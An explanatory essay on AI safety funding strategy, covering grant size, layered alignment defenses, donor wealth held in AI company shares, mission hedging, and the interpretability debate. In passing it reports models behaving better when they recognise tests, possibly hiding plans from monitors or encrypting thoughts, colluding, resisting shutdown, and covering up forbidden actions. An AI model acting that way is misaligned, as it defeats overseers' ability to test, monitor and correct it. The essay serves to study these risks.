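Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, estimated the response curve for 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They assumed that a researcher's impact is proportional to funding raised to the power b, and measured impact by number of papers, total citations, citations to the most cited paper, and number of highly cited papers. Of the twelve estimates of b, one for each measure in each field, eleven were below 1. The other, for total citations in chemistry, was 1.14, but was too uncertain to distinguish from 1. For citations to the most cited paper in biology, b was 0.57, so half the funding predicted about 67% as many citations.

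Funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact between researchers, and this unpredictability is another reason to spread money. On average, the most cited paper by a researcher with twice the usual grant had 58% more citations than the most cited paper by a researcher with the usual grant. But it had 14% fewer than the most cited paper by either member of a random pair who each had the usual grant. Two smaller grants also produced 20% more highly cited papers than one large grant. A pair has two chances at an extreme result, and the larger grant didn't improve one researcher's chances enough to make up for having only one.

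These comparisons are between different researchers, so they can't show exactly how more money would affect the same researcher. If better researchers win larger grants, the true effect of money is even smaller. If some research is more expensive, the true effect could be larger, although Fortin and Currie think costs varied little among these grants. They also found that researchers whose funding rose didn't become more productive on average. But when they left out the smallest grants, below roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year, b for the number of papers rose to 0.98 in biology and 1.12 in chemistry, which means that above that level, researchers with half the money published about half as many papers.

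Later evidence from Japan supports the same conclusion. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* counts how often funded researchers in life science and medicine worked on topics that were about to become important. Researchers with larger grants each produced more of these topics, but the smallest grants produced the most per yen. Schemes that gave small amounts to varied researchers without outstanding records also produced more per yen.

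The main argument for concentrating funding is that researchers perform very unequally. According to *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, Hicks and Katz think that funding should be even more concentrated than it is, and that no official would dare to match the real inequality in performance. In Fortin and Currie's data, however, researchers with high impact in one period usually had high impact in the next, and whether their funding had risen or fallen made little difference. A strong record is a good reason to fund someone, but it doesn't show that doubling their grant would double their output.

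A better argument for large grants is that some research can't be done on a small budget. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that small grants may never pay for shared equipment such as telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers. It adds that small groups often lack the critical mass for productive exchange. *Science policies*, written from the perspective of evolutionary biologists, accepts only one argument for putting a lot of money into a few projects, which is that some breakthroughs are expensive.

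AI safety includes both kinds of work. A theorist who needs little beyond a salary is like the Canadian researchers, while a team that trains its own large models is more like the telescope. A funder could give many small grants to theorists and still make one very large grant for computing power.

### Barbells and divided gifts

Long shots don't have to make up the whole portfolio. The barbell strategy that Nassim Taleb popularized puts most of the money, say 90%, into the safest assets and the rest into highly speculative ones, with nothing in between. Even if the speculative part loses everything, the investor loses only about 10%. Someone who holds medium-risk assets may also expect to lose no more than 10%, but that expectation depends on a risk estimate, and such estimates are often badly wrong when tails are fat.

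This protection matters most to someone whose losses reduce what they can invest later. A foundation with a fixed annual budget doesn't have that problem, so it should fund safe projects only if their own results justify the money.

The barbell in *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* differs in combining options that are extreme on different criteria, all of which may be risky. In a comment, niplav added that it works best when there are few criteria that one doesn't want to compare. But extra criteria aren't an obstacle in themselves if returns are proportional to funding and scores have Pareto tails. With five criteria, 1,000 options and a tail index of 1.5, a budget split among five specialists typically gets about 27 on each criterion, while the balanced option's weakest score is typically 2.6. The problem is that a fifth of the budget may be too little for a specialist to work. Because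 of the winner's curse, niplav also suggested backing several top options on each criterion, which would divide the money further.

Lucius Caviola and Stefan Schubert recommend that donors split their gifts between a favorite charity and a highly effective one. This works because many donors who would refuse to abandon their favorite will agree to a split. An even split gives the effective charity half as much as a complete switch would, so proposing it does more good if more than twice as many donors agree.

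A donor who cares only about doing the most good has no such reason to split a small gift, and should give everything to the more effective charity. Splitting makes sense for donors who also value loyalty to a cause and won't trade it off against effectiveness. It could also help a foundation whose board members disagree about which cause matters most. They may prefer two strong projects to one mediocre project that they can all tolerate.

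### When safety methods fail together

Layered safety measures, which engineers call defense in depth, follow the same arithmetic as the twenty long shots, because disaster occurs only if every layer fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten layers that each have a 10% chance of failing. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, far lower than for a single method that fails 1% of the time. If failures are perfectly correlated, the chance remains 10%, and the other nine layers add no protection.

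Even a small shared risk removes most of the benefit of multiple layers. Suppose each layer still fails 10% of the time, but there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten at once. The chance of total failure is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if the layers failed independently. Adding ten more layers with the same weakness would leave the chance at about 1%. Adding one layer that fails half the time but doesn't share the weakness would cut it to about 0.5%. This supports Dung and Mai's view that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails under different conditions.

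To find out which methods share weaknesses, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques:

- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- **AI feedback** uses ratings from another model that follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization** uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.
- **Debate** has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
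- **Representation engineering** finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person divide hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.

They judged each technique against seven conditions that could defeat it. The table lists the conditions under which each is likely to fail.

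| Technique | Likely to fail if |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly; models learn to deceive early in training; narrow training causes broad misbehavior; judging answers is as hard as producing them; good behavior in training doesn't carry over |
| AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization | any of the above; models collude |
| Debate | any of the conditions for human feedback except early deception; models collude (high cost: unclear) |
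| Representation engineering | models learn to deceive early; good behavior doesn't carry over |
| Scientist AI | developers won't pay its high cost (sudden jumps and collusion: unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | developers won't pay its high cost; good behavior doesn't carry over |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization require few resources and fit easily into current training, but all three fail under the same five conditions. Combining them therefore provides much less protection than combining three techniques that fail independently. The most common weakness is poor generalization from training, which affects every technique except Scientist AI.

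Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since poor generalization is the only condition that clearly causes both to fail. But under most of the other conditions, only one of the two would still work, leaving no backup if that one failed. It is also unclear whether debate can fit into current training methods.

The ratings are exploratory judgments, not experimental results, and some are inconsistent. For example, Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their summary, but warn in their discussion that models working on different parts of a task might deceive people or collude. The broad grouping is more convincing than any single rating, because techniques that rely on the same training process plausibly fail for the same reasons.

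A research portfolio can be more varied than the defenses of any one AI system. Developers may be unable to combine Scientist AI with today's models, but a funder can support both lines of research. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve, so that developers can switch to them if, for example, models begin to resist shutdown.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, applies the layered model to humanity's survival. People survive if at least one of four things happens: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Because the layers may be dependent, Cappelen and colleagues estimate each one's chance of working given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer independently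 has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is about 6%. If the first has a 50% chance of failing and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is about 26%.

Funders can judge a new project in the same way, by asking how likely it is to succeed if everything else they support fails. Adding a twenty-first project with the same 5% chance to the twenty independent projects would raise the chance of at least one success by 1.8 percentage points. If all twenty-one relied on the single premise with a 25% chance of being true, the new one would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

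## What should funders do with fortunes tied to AI companies?

In mid-2026 a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, estimated that donors would give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion that year, and that the total was growing by about 60% a year. About $1.2 billion of that would come from Coefficient Giving, which Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz created. Smaller donors include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whose grants through one fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024.

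Far larger sums may follow. Nearly all of that money is in shares of two AI companies, so the donors hold a very concentrated bet before they make any grants.

### Shares in two companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The table lists the main charitable holdings in Anthropic, valued at the offering price, and the holdings of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, as of the end of 2025.

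| Holding | Value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (5% of the company) | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Pledge by Anthropic's seven founders (80% of their shares) | $112 billion | Mostly by November 2027, if they keep to it |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | No timetable |

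The total is about $415 billion, roughly 260 times what AI safety nonprofits were to receive in 2026, but much of it is uncertain. In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The shares' closing price ranged from $88 to $97 in their first three days of trading.

The value of the founders' pledge also rose more than fivefold in ten months. In January, when *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) described the pledge, it was worth about $21 billion, based on Forbes's estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's fortune.

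The Public Benefit Fund has a convex payoff. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the offering price and the board adds the 2%, a 50% rise in the share price, to $124.50, would more than double the fund, from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

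The OpenAI Foundation has so far spent little of its wealth. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its assets, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The pace has since picked up. The Chinese news site TMTPost (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December and has paid out several hundred million. The foundation's three priority programs include AI resilience and curing diseases.

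Only a fraction of these fortunes is likely to reach AI safety. Anthropic's founders haven't chosen recipients, and the company's main example of what its fund might address is lost jobs. The LessWrong post guessed that about 7% of Anthropic's total value would go to good AI safety work:

- founders own 10% of the company and will spend 17% of that well (1.7% of the company);
- employees own about 25% and will spend 14% of that well (3.5%);
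- investors own about 65%, of which committed AI safety donors hold a twentieth and will spend 70% well (2.3%).

These add up to 7.5%, which the post rounded down. Later figures suggest the employees' part is too high. The post assumed that employees had pledged 65% of their shares. At the offering price, those pledged shares would be worth over $200 billion, about three times the $66 billion in the table. With the $66 billion figure and the same proportion spent well, the total falls to about 5% of the company, or $73 billion. That would still pay for 46 years of AI safety grants at the 2026 rate.

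Commenters on the post disagreed about how well these donors would choose. One argued that people who own Anthropic shares mostly think it acceptable to build more capable AI, so they will fund the kind of inoffensive research that AI companies already do. Another replied that Anthropic's leaders appear to favor a slightly slower pace, since the company has said it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The first commenter answered that the leaders' behavior doesn't match this, and that they are unlikely to spend their fortunes on campaigns for a pause. Nobody can test these predictions until the founders start giving. But donors who made their money in one company probably share many assumptions, and if all the projects they fund depend on those assumptions, the projects can all fail at once.

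### What another billion dollars might buy

The post also estimated that another $1 billion for AI safety nonprofits would reduce the probability of an AI takeover by about 15 basis points, or 0.15 percentage points. This is one person's judgment, unsupported by measurements, and the post warns that many of its figures are unstable.

According to the post, though, nonprofits can absorb only a small part of the available money. Funding all of them until superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives would cost about $7 billion in today's money. The best use for tens of billions more would be to buy computing power when AI research begins to accelerate rapidly, and use it to run AI systems that do safety research. The post's estimate for this is about 4 basis points per billion dollars invested now, or perhaps 10 if donors invest unusually well in the meantime.

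The $7 billion figure assumes that nonprofits' spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold annually, while investments double every year, so a dollar invested now would pay for more work the later it was spent. If investments earned 7% a year instead, five years of that spending would cost $24 billion in today's money, compared with $4.5 billion if they doubled. Whether AI safety has far more money than it can use therefore depends partly on a stock market forecast.

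The post advises donors to sell most of their Anthropic shares as soon as they can, but to invest the proceeds very aggressively. It forecasts that AI companies will grow from 4% of the world's wealth to 60%, so an average AI investment would gain fifteenfold relative to everything else. It suggests that donors could multiply their share of global wealth 400 times on average by borrowing money and choosing better investments.

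One objection was that borrowing can wipe out an investor even if the forecast is only slightly wrong. Another was that the best investments can absorb only so much money, and some of the growth will come from companies that outsiders can't yet buy. The post's figures support the second objection. Seven percent of Anthropic was then about 0.02% of the world's wealth, so a 400-fold gain would leave AI safety donors owning about 8% of the total. Donors as a group could not find enough investments that good, though a small donor might.

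### How much of one company to keep

We can check the advice to sell with the Merton share, the fraction of wealth a donor should hold in an investment. It equals the investment's expected return above a safe asset divided by γσ², where γ is the donor's risk aversion and σ is the investment's volatility. Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, uses a γ of 1.5 and assumes that a typical holding a donor would like to sell has an expected return 5 percentage points above the cost of borrowing and a volatility of 30%. Under these assumptions, the donor should keep 0.05 / (1.5 × 0.09), or 37% of their wealth, in that holding.

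A newly listed AI company may be much more volatile than that. Annual volatility of 60% corresponds to daily moves of about 4%, and Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day. In the table, γ stays at 1.5 and the other two inputs vary.

| Expected return above the safe asset | Volatility 30% | Volatility 60% | Volatility 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | 74% | 19% | 8% |
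| 20% | 148% | 37% | 16% |
| 40% | 296% | 74% | 33% |

Doubling the expected return doubles the share, and doubling the volatility cuts it to a quarter. Someone whose whole fortune is in one company should sell most of it in eight of the twelve cases and should borrow to buy more in two.

Investors can estimate volatility fairly quickly from past prices, but they can learn very little about expected returns that way. At a volatility of 60%, even ten years of prices would leave a standard error of 19 percentage points in the estimated annual return. An error of that size changes the Merton share by 35 percentage points. Anthropic had traded publicly for only three weeks by early December.

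Diversification is a stronger reason to sell because it doesn't require a donor to be pessimistic about AI. Suppose a donor expects each of ten AI companies, including Anthropic, to return 20% a year more than the safe rate. Each company has a volatility of 60%, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. An equal mix of the ten has the same expected return but a volatility of 44%. The donor should put 67% of their wealth into the mix, or about 7% into each company, compared with 37% into Anthropic if it were the only choice. Even a donor who is very optimistic about AI can therefore have good reason to sell most of a large Anthropic holding.

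Under the same assumptions, leverage, or investing with borrowed money, is dangerous. Median wealth grows by roughly the expected return minus half the variance. A fortune entirely in Anthropic would have median growth of about 2% a year above the safe rate, compared with 10% for one entirely in the ten-company mix. Borrowing to double the investment in the mix doubles the average return but cuts median growth to about zero. Borrowing to triple it makes the median fortune shrink by about a quarter each year. If the mix doubled in value each year on average, as the LessWrong post supposes for its investments, the best position under the formula would be 2.3 times one's wealth, with the excess borrowed. Whether to use leverage therefore depends mainly on expected returns, the input that donors know least about.

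Anthropic employees mostly can't sell their shares before spring 2027, and the founders may have to keep some until November. If annual volatility is 60% and the median outcome is no change in price, the shares have about a one in six chance of falling by a third or more in six months. Other donors can offset some of this risk now by holding fewer AI shares, since the Merton share applies to donors as a group.

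### Mission hedging

Another argument for keeping AI shares is that they are likely to rise when the danger from AI is greatest. Holding them would be a form of mission hedging, which means owning assets that gain value when the problem a donor cares about gets worse, so that the donor has more money when it is most useful.

Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that a dollar for AI safety does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. A diversified portfolio turns $1 into $1.10 in both cases, which does 2.2 units of good on average. AI shares turn $1 into $1.50 if progress is fast and $0.60 if it is slow. Their average value is lower, at $1.05, but they do 2.55 units of good on average. Mission hedging works here because the shares are worth more when money is more useful. If fast progress left so little time that a dollar did only half a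 unit of good, the AI shares would do about 0.68 units on average, compared with 0.83 for the diversified portfolio.

Tallinn's policy has been roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He has explained that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed more if AI progresses faster.

Dickens tested the idea by modeling a donor who sells an unsuitable holding and puts the proceeds into either a leveraged version of the portfolio with the best balance of risk and return, or a hedge such as AI company shares. In the main version, the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. Dickens compares research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might be the one researchers need. If AI takes a long time, someone else would probably draw the same idea later anyway, so funding it now makes less difference.

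In a simplified version of this model, mission hedging is worth as much as an extra annual return of

ρ × σ(hedge) × σ(AI progress)

where ρ is the correlation between the hedge and AI progress. Dickens estimated the volatility of AI progress at between 4% and 20% from industry revenues, benchmark scores and forecasts, with an average of about 14%. The hedge had an assumed volatility of 25% and a correlation of 0.3 at best. Multiplying these gives only about 1 percentage point a year.

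That is too little to make up for the hedge's lower return. Dickens assumed that the hedge earns 5 points above the cost of borrowing. A global portfolio leveraged to the same volatility would earn about 8.3, so the hedge is still more than 2 points behind. This comparison leaves out some diversification that the hedge provides. The hedge did win under some of the assumptions Dickens tried, but it usually lost. In a second version of the model, in which wealth keeps compounding until transformative AI arrives, no plausible inputs favored the hedge.

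The correlation is the figure most likely to have changed since 2022. AI was then a small part of large companies like Google, and Dickens used semiconductor shares as a substitute, but these tracked AI progress hardly better than the American stock market did. Investors can now buy shares in a company that sells little except AI. If those shares had a volatility of 60%, AI progress had a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between them were 0.7, the hedge would be worth about 8 percentage points a year. In the table of Merton shares, that would raise the best holding from 19% to 34% for someone who expects a 10% return above the safe rate. A better hedge could reverse Dickens's conclusion, but it wouldn't justify keeping a whole fortune in one company.

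Anthropic shares may also be a poor mission hedge. A donor who considers Anthropic the most responsible developer should want more money if a less careful rival takes the lead, but Anthropic's shares would probably do badly in that case. The LessWrong post adds that if Anthropic does well, many other donors will also be rich and will fund the best opportunities sooner. A mission hedger who accepts these arguments should sell Anthropic shares and buy shares in its competitors.

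Some investments may also make the problem worse. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and a critic told Tallinn that this had helped another developer of advanced AI get started. Tallinn replied that the company would have raised the money anyway, but agreed that investing signals approval and said this had given him pause. The objection is weaker for shares bought on a stock exchange, because the money goes to the previous owner, not the company.

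### Giving now or later

Donors who sell their stakes must decide whether to spend the money now or invest it. One donor, writing before Anthropic's public offering, imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would raise its budget by 10% this year but only 1% next year.

More generally, suppose that each year's work matters equally and that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to that year's total spending raised to the power −γ. If total spending will be g times as high next year, $1 has to grow to at least g^γ dollars by then to justify waiting.

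| Total giving next year | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times this year's | $1.26 | $1.60 | $2.02 |
| 10 times this year's | $3.16 | $10 | $32 |

An ordinary return of 7% isn't enough to justify waiting in any of these cases. If investments doubled every year, waiting would be better in the first row unless γ was about 1.5, but it would never be better in the second. The LessWrong post's estimates also favor current grants. They imply that a dollar given to nonprofits now does nearly four times as much good as one that donors save for computing power, and about one and a half times as much even if donors invest the savings unusually well. The post concludes that donors are spending too little now, although they should still save most of the money because current projects can't absorb it.

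According to another 2026 proposal, AI safety needs donors who can act quickly and take risks before the new fortunes arrive. The reasons given are that new organizations need years to earn the trust of officials and journalists, and that young researchers are choosing now between safety and other careers. Large foundations tend to expand organizations that already exist, so whoever pays for a project's first year may determine what gets tens of millions later. Good projects often wait three to six months for an answer from existing funders, according to the proposal. Under the proposal, Anthropic employees could borrow against their future giving, or agree to swaps in which another donor funds AI safety now and the employee supports that donor's cause later.

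Borrowing makes the concentration problem worse, because the debt remains if the shares collapse. Swaps avoid this for the employee but pass the risk to the other donor. Grantees should also be careful, because a project that hires staff on the strength of a revocable pledge is exposed to Anthropic's share price. Bankman-Fried's promised donations disappeared with FTX, and in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the head of one animal welfare charity says effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on one funder.

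AI safety also has too few people to choose grants. Another author estimated in 2026 that the field has only 30 to 60 grantmakers, and that three people at Coefficient Giving handled $140 million of technical grants in a year. At that rate, about $47 million each, spending $10 billion a year would take more than 200 grantmakers. Hiring them is one of the clearest reasons to spend early, because without them later money will either sit unspent or go to projects that nobody has examined closely.

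### Broad and narrow programs

The same author proposed ways to spend billions despite that shortage, by using industries that already spend such sums. The first was mass media. A documentary about the dangers of AI sold about 64,000 cinema tickets in the United States, whereas *The Social Dilemma*, a film about social media, reached 100 million households on Netflix. The second was politics. AI companies spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, one of the main safety groups, spent $310,000.

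These figures show how small the safety campaign was, but not what a larger one would achieve. They also suggest that lobbying could not use billions of dollars, since $1 billion would be nearly ten times what the whole industry spent in a year. Large campaigns would therefore have to spend mostly on media and elections, where money draws attention more reliably than it changes votes or laws. Funders could start with trials in a few regions and measure whether people's priorities change before paying for a national campaign.

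How broad a funding program should be depends on its budget. Suppose ten neglected areas each receive $5 million a year, and the value produced in each is the logarithm of its total funding. A donor with $10 million does about 1.7 times as much good by dividing it equally among all ten as by giving it all to one, but the cost of learning about nine more fields could easily cancel that gain, especially if each needs a minimum grant. A foundation with $5 billion does nearly seven times as much good by spreading the money, because a single area would run out of good uses for it long before it was all spent. A narrow program, such as one that backs only ambitious theory, is therefore much easier to defend for a small donor than for a very large one.

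Small donors can also concentrate on work that the new fortunes can't or won't support. Anthropic says it will not use the equity in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving, although the company separately gave $40 million in 2026 to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Canelakes. Federal law caps what one person may give directly to a candidate, so a thousand modest donors can directly give a candidate more than one billionaire can. Organizations that test AI models for danger lose credibility if they take money from the companies whose models they test, so a dollar from someone with no stake in AI may be worth several dollars to them from someone who has one.

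## Should researchers pursue complete solutions or partial ones?

A foundation with billions can fund both ambitious theory and modest experiments, but a researcher has only one career. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have argued since late 2025 about whether to seek a complete understanding of a model or use a partial one.

### Google DeepMind's change of plan

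A neural network computes its answers using billions of numbers set by training, and reading those numbers doesn't explain the answers. The most ambitious interpretability researchers hoped to reverse-engineer the whole process. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once valued this goal because it had a small chance of an enormous payoff. By 2025 he thought the most ambitious version was "probably dead", as his interviewer, Wiblin, put it.

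In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a more modest program in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They wrote that progress toward complete understanding had disappointed them, and that most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and act on their own. They advised researchers to pick a concrete problem that matters for advanced AI, find a "proxy task" that measures progress on today's models, and try the simplest method first.

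Advocates of partial solutions take their main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time, largely because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well during them. When researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to suspecting a test and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this without understanding the rest of the network.

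DeepMind's own experience was less encouraging. Its team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's internal activity into concepts people can read. The team measured how accurately the autoencoders reproduced the original activity, but nobody could say how a smaller error would help. The team learned more from testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were useful mainly for discovering things that nobody was looking for.

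A member of OpenAI's interpretability team replied within days, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The reply compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it seems to work. Someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and complete understanding would be more likely to carry over to them, or at least to let researchers know before a method fails.

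The reply also points to progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI had to train new models specially to be simple, so the comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. The next target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

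### What is half an understanding worth?

We can describe the dispute with a curve that shows how safety changes as understanding of the network increases. The curve's shape depends on what people want to know about the network.

Suppose people can read a random share s of a network's many parts. If a harmful plan leaves traces in five parts, a monitor needs to read only one of them, and the chance that at least one is readable is 1 − (1 − s)⁵. To verify a calculation that uses 20 parts, people need to read all 20, and the chance that they can is s²⁰.

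| Share of parts people can read | Chance of spotting the plan | Chance of vouching for the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 97% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 82% |

The value of understanding a network is concave when the goal is to spot problems, because a half-understood network is worth nearly as much as a fully understood one. It is convex when the goal is to certify that a model is safe, because half an understanding is then worth almost nothing. A coin flip between complete understanding and none would therefore be much worse than half an understanding for monitoring, but much better for certification. The work on Sonnet 4.5 was monitoring, whereas the OpenAI researcher wants to know that a model works for the right reasons.

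The monitor's curve changes if the model hides its plans. Training a model until the monitor stops raising alarms may teach it to keep its plans in the parts nobody can read, and the 97% in the table could then fall to zero. One commenter on the OpenAI researcher's post thinks this limits how useful any pragmatic interpretability can be. Another adds that a capable AI might encrypt its thoughts. Partial understanding may therefore be most useful before models start trying to evade it.

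Partial understanding can also be worse than none if it misleads people. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights instead of trained ones. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Similarly, a developer who believed Sonnet 4.5's initial perfect score would have been worse off than one who had run no test.

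The ambitious program, by contrast, may be pursuing a goal that doesn't exist. A third commenter argued that a model absorbs so much detail from the world that no person could hold it all in mind. Even a reliable answer to one question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Researchers could settle for strong but incomplete arguments, though the commenter saw little difference between that and the pragmatic program.

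### Are individual neurons readable after all?

The odds of complete understanding looked better by the end of 2026. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting networks one neuron at a time. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines its inputs into a single number. One reason they gave up was a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so they represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to separate those concepts.

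In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the early evidence for the packing theory. Counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

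In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a given passage or to a random one. Replacing a removed neuron with a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the repairable damage. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic reached a compatible result, finding that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

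These findings concern the readability of single parts, but certifying a model also depends on how many parts there are. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model must keep active to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) almost as well as it does with all of them. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Under the strict rule in the table, someone who can read 99% of parts has an 82% chance of reading every part of a 20-part calculation, but less than a 1% chance with 500 parts. That rule is too harsh for real networks, where many neurons overlap and a single unread one seldom matters. Even so, readable neurons are more useful for monitoring a model than for certifying it.

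A model's neurons already have practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons can be used to steer a model's behavior about as well as trained methods can. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had hidden in a model. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

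Anthropic's interpretability team shifted toward partial solutions, even though the findings about neurons may have made complete understanding more likely. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), the company had called interpretability research one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December 3, 2026, the team had moved much of its effort to work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Partial understanding had become more useful because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can catch fewer problems by reading what they write. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why.

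### Theory for superintelligence

Partial methods look much worse to people who worry mainly about superintelligence. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, for example, describes a grantmaker who expects most interpretability research to do harm and backs technical work only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. Most of the projects the grantmaker favors are theoretical, including attempts to use automated researchers to develop methods with provable guarantees. The grantmaker also supports efforts to delay superintelligence and explain its dangers.

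Pursuing only complete solutions leaves out much of the field. Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, can give warnings but can't fix the problem. Control research, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are hostile, is also left out because its founders accept that it won't be enough for superintelligence.

The grantmaker thinks that engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and cyberattacks together pose an existential risk in the low tens of percent. Unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly be catastrophic given the current state of theory. The size of the risk from superintelligence affects which danger is more useful to reduce. Suppose the other dangers carry a 20% risk, superintelligence carries a 95% risk, and the two are independent. The chance of surviving both is then 4%. Halving the other dangers raises it only to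 4.5%, but cutting the risk from superintelligence by 5 percentage points doubles it to 8%. If superintelligence carries a 30% risk instead, the chance of surviving both is 56%. Halving the other dangers raises it to 63%, while the same 5-point cut raises it only to 60%.

A high risk alone doesn't rule out partial methods, since they might provide that 5-point cut. To rule them out, the grantmaker also has to believe that a method that doesn't scale to superintelligence gives almost no protection against it, so the response curve stays flat until close to a complete solution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the same divide in opinions of Anthropic. The company looks good to people who think the problems are hard but solvable with its approaches, while things look grim to people who think the problems are much harder than that.

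Incremental research could help even if that flat curve is right. Suppose partial methods have a 50% chance of keeping the first capable automated researchers honest, and honest automated researchers have a 30% chance of finding a method that works for superintelligence. The chance of success is then 15%, even though the partial methods are never used on a superintelligent system. The grantmaker wants automated researchers to work on theory, but declines to fund most of the research that could show whether their results can be trusted. That would be a poor rule for the whole field, but it is reasonable for a donor making small grants if others already fund enough of that research, and the grantmaker does consider evaluations heavily overfunded.

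A critic commenting on DeepMind's post complained that much of AI safety no longer tries to solve the problem. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many people don't believe survival requires a deep theory of intelligence. A third did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought that modest approaches could greatly reduce the risk.

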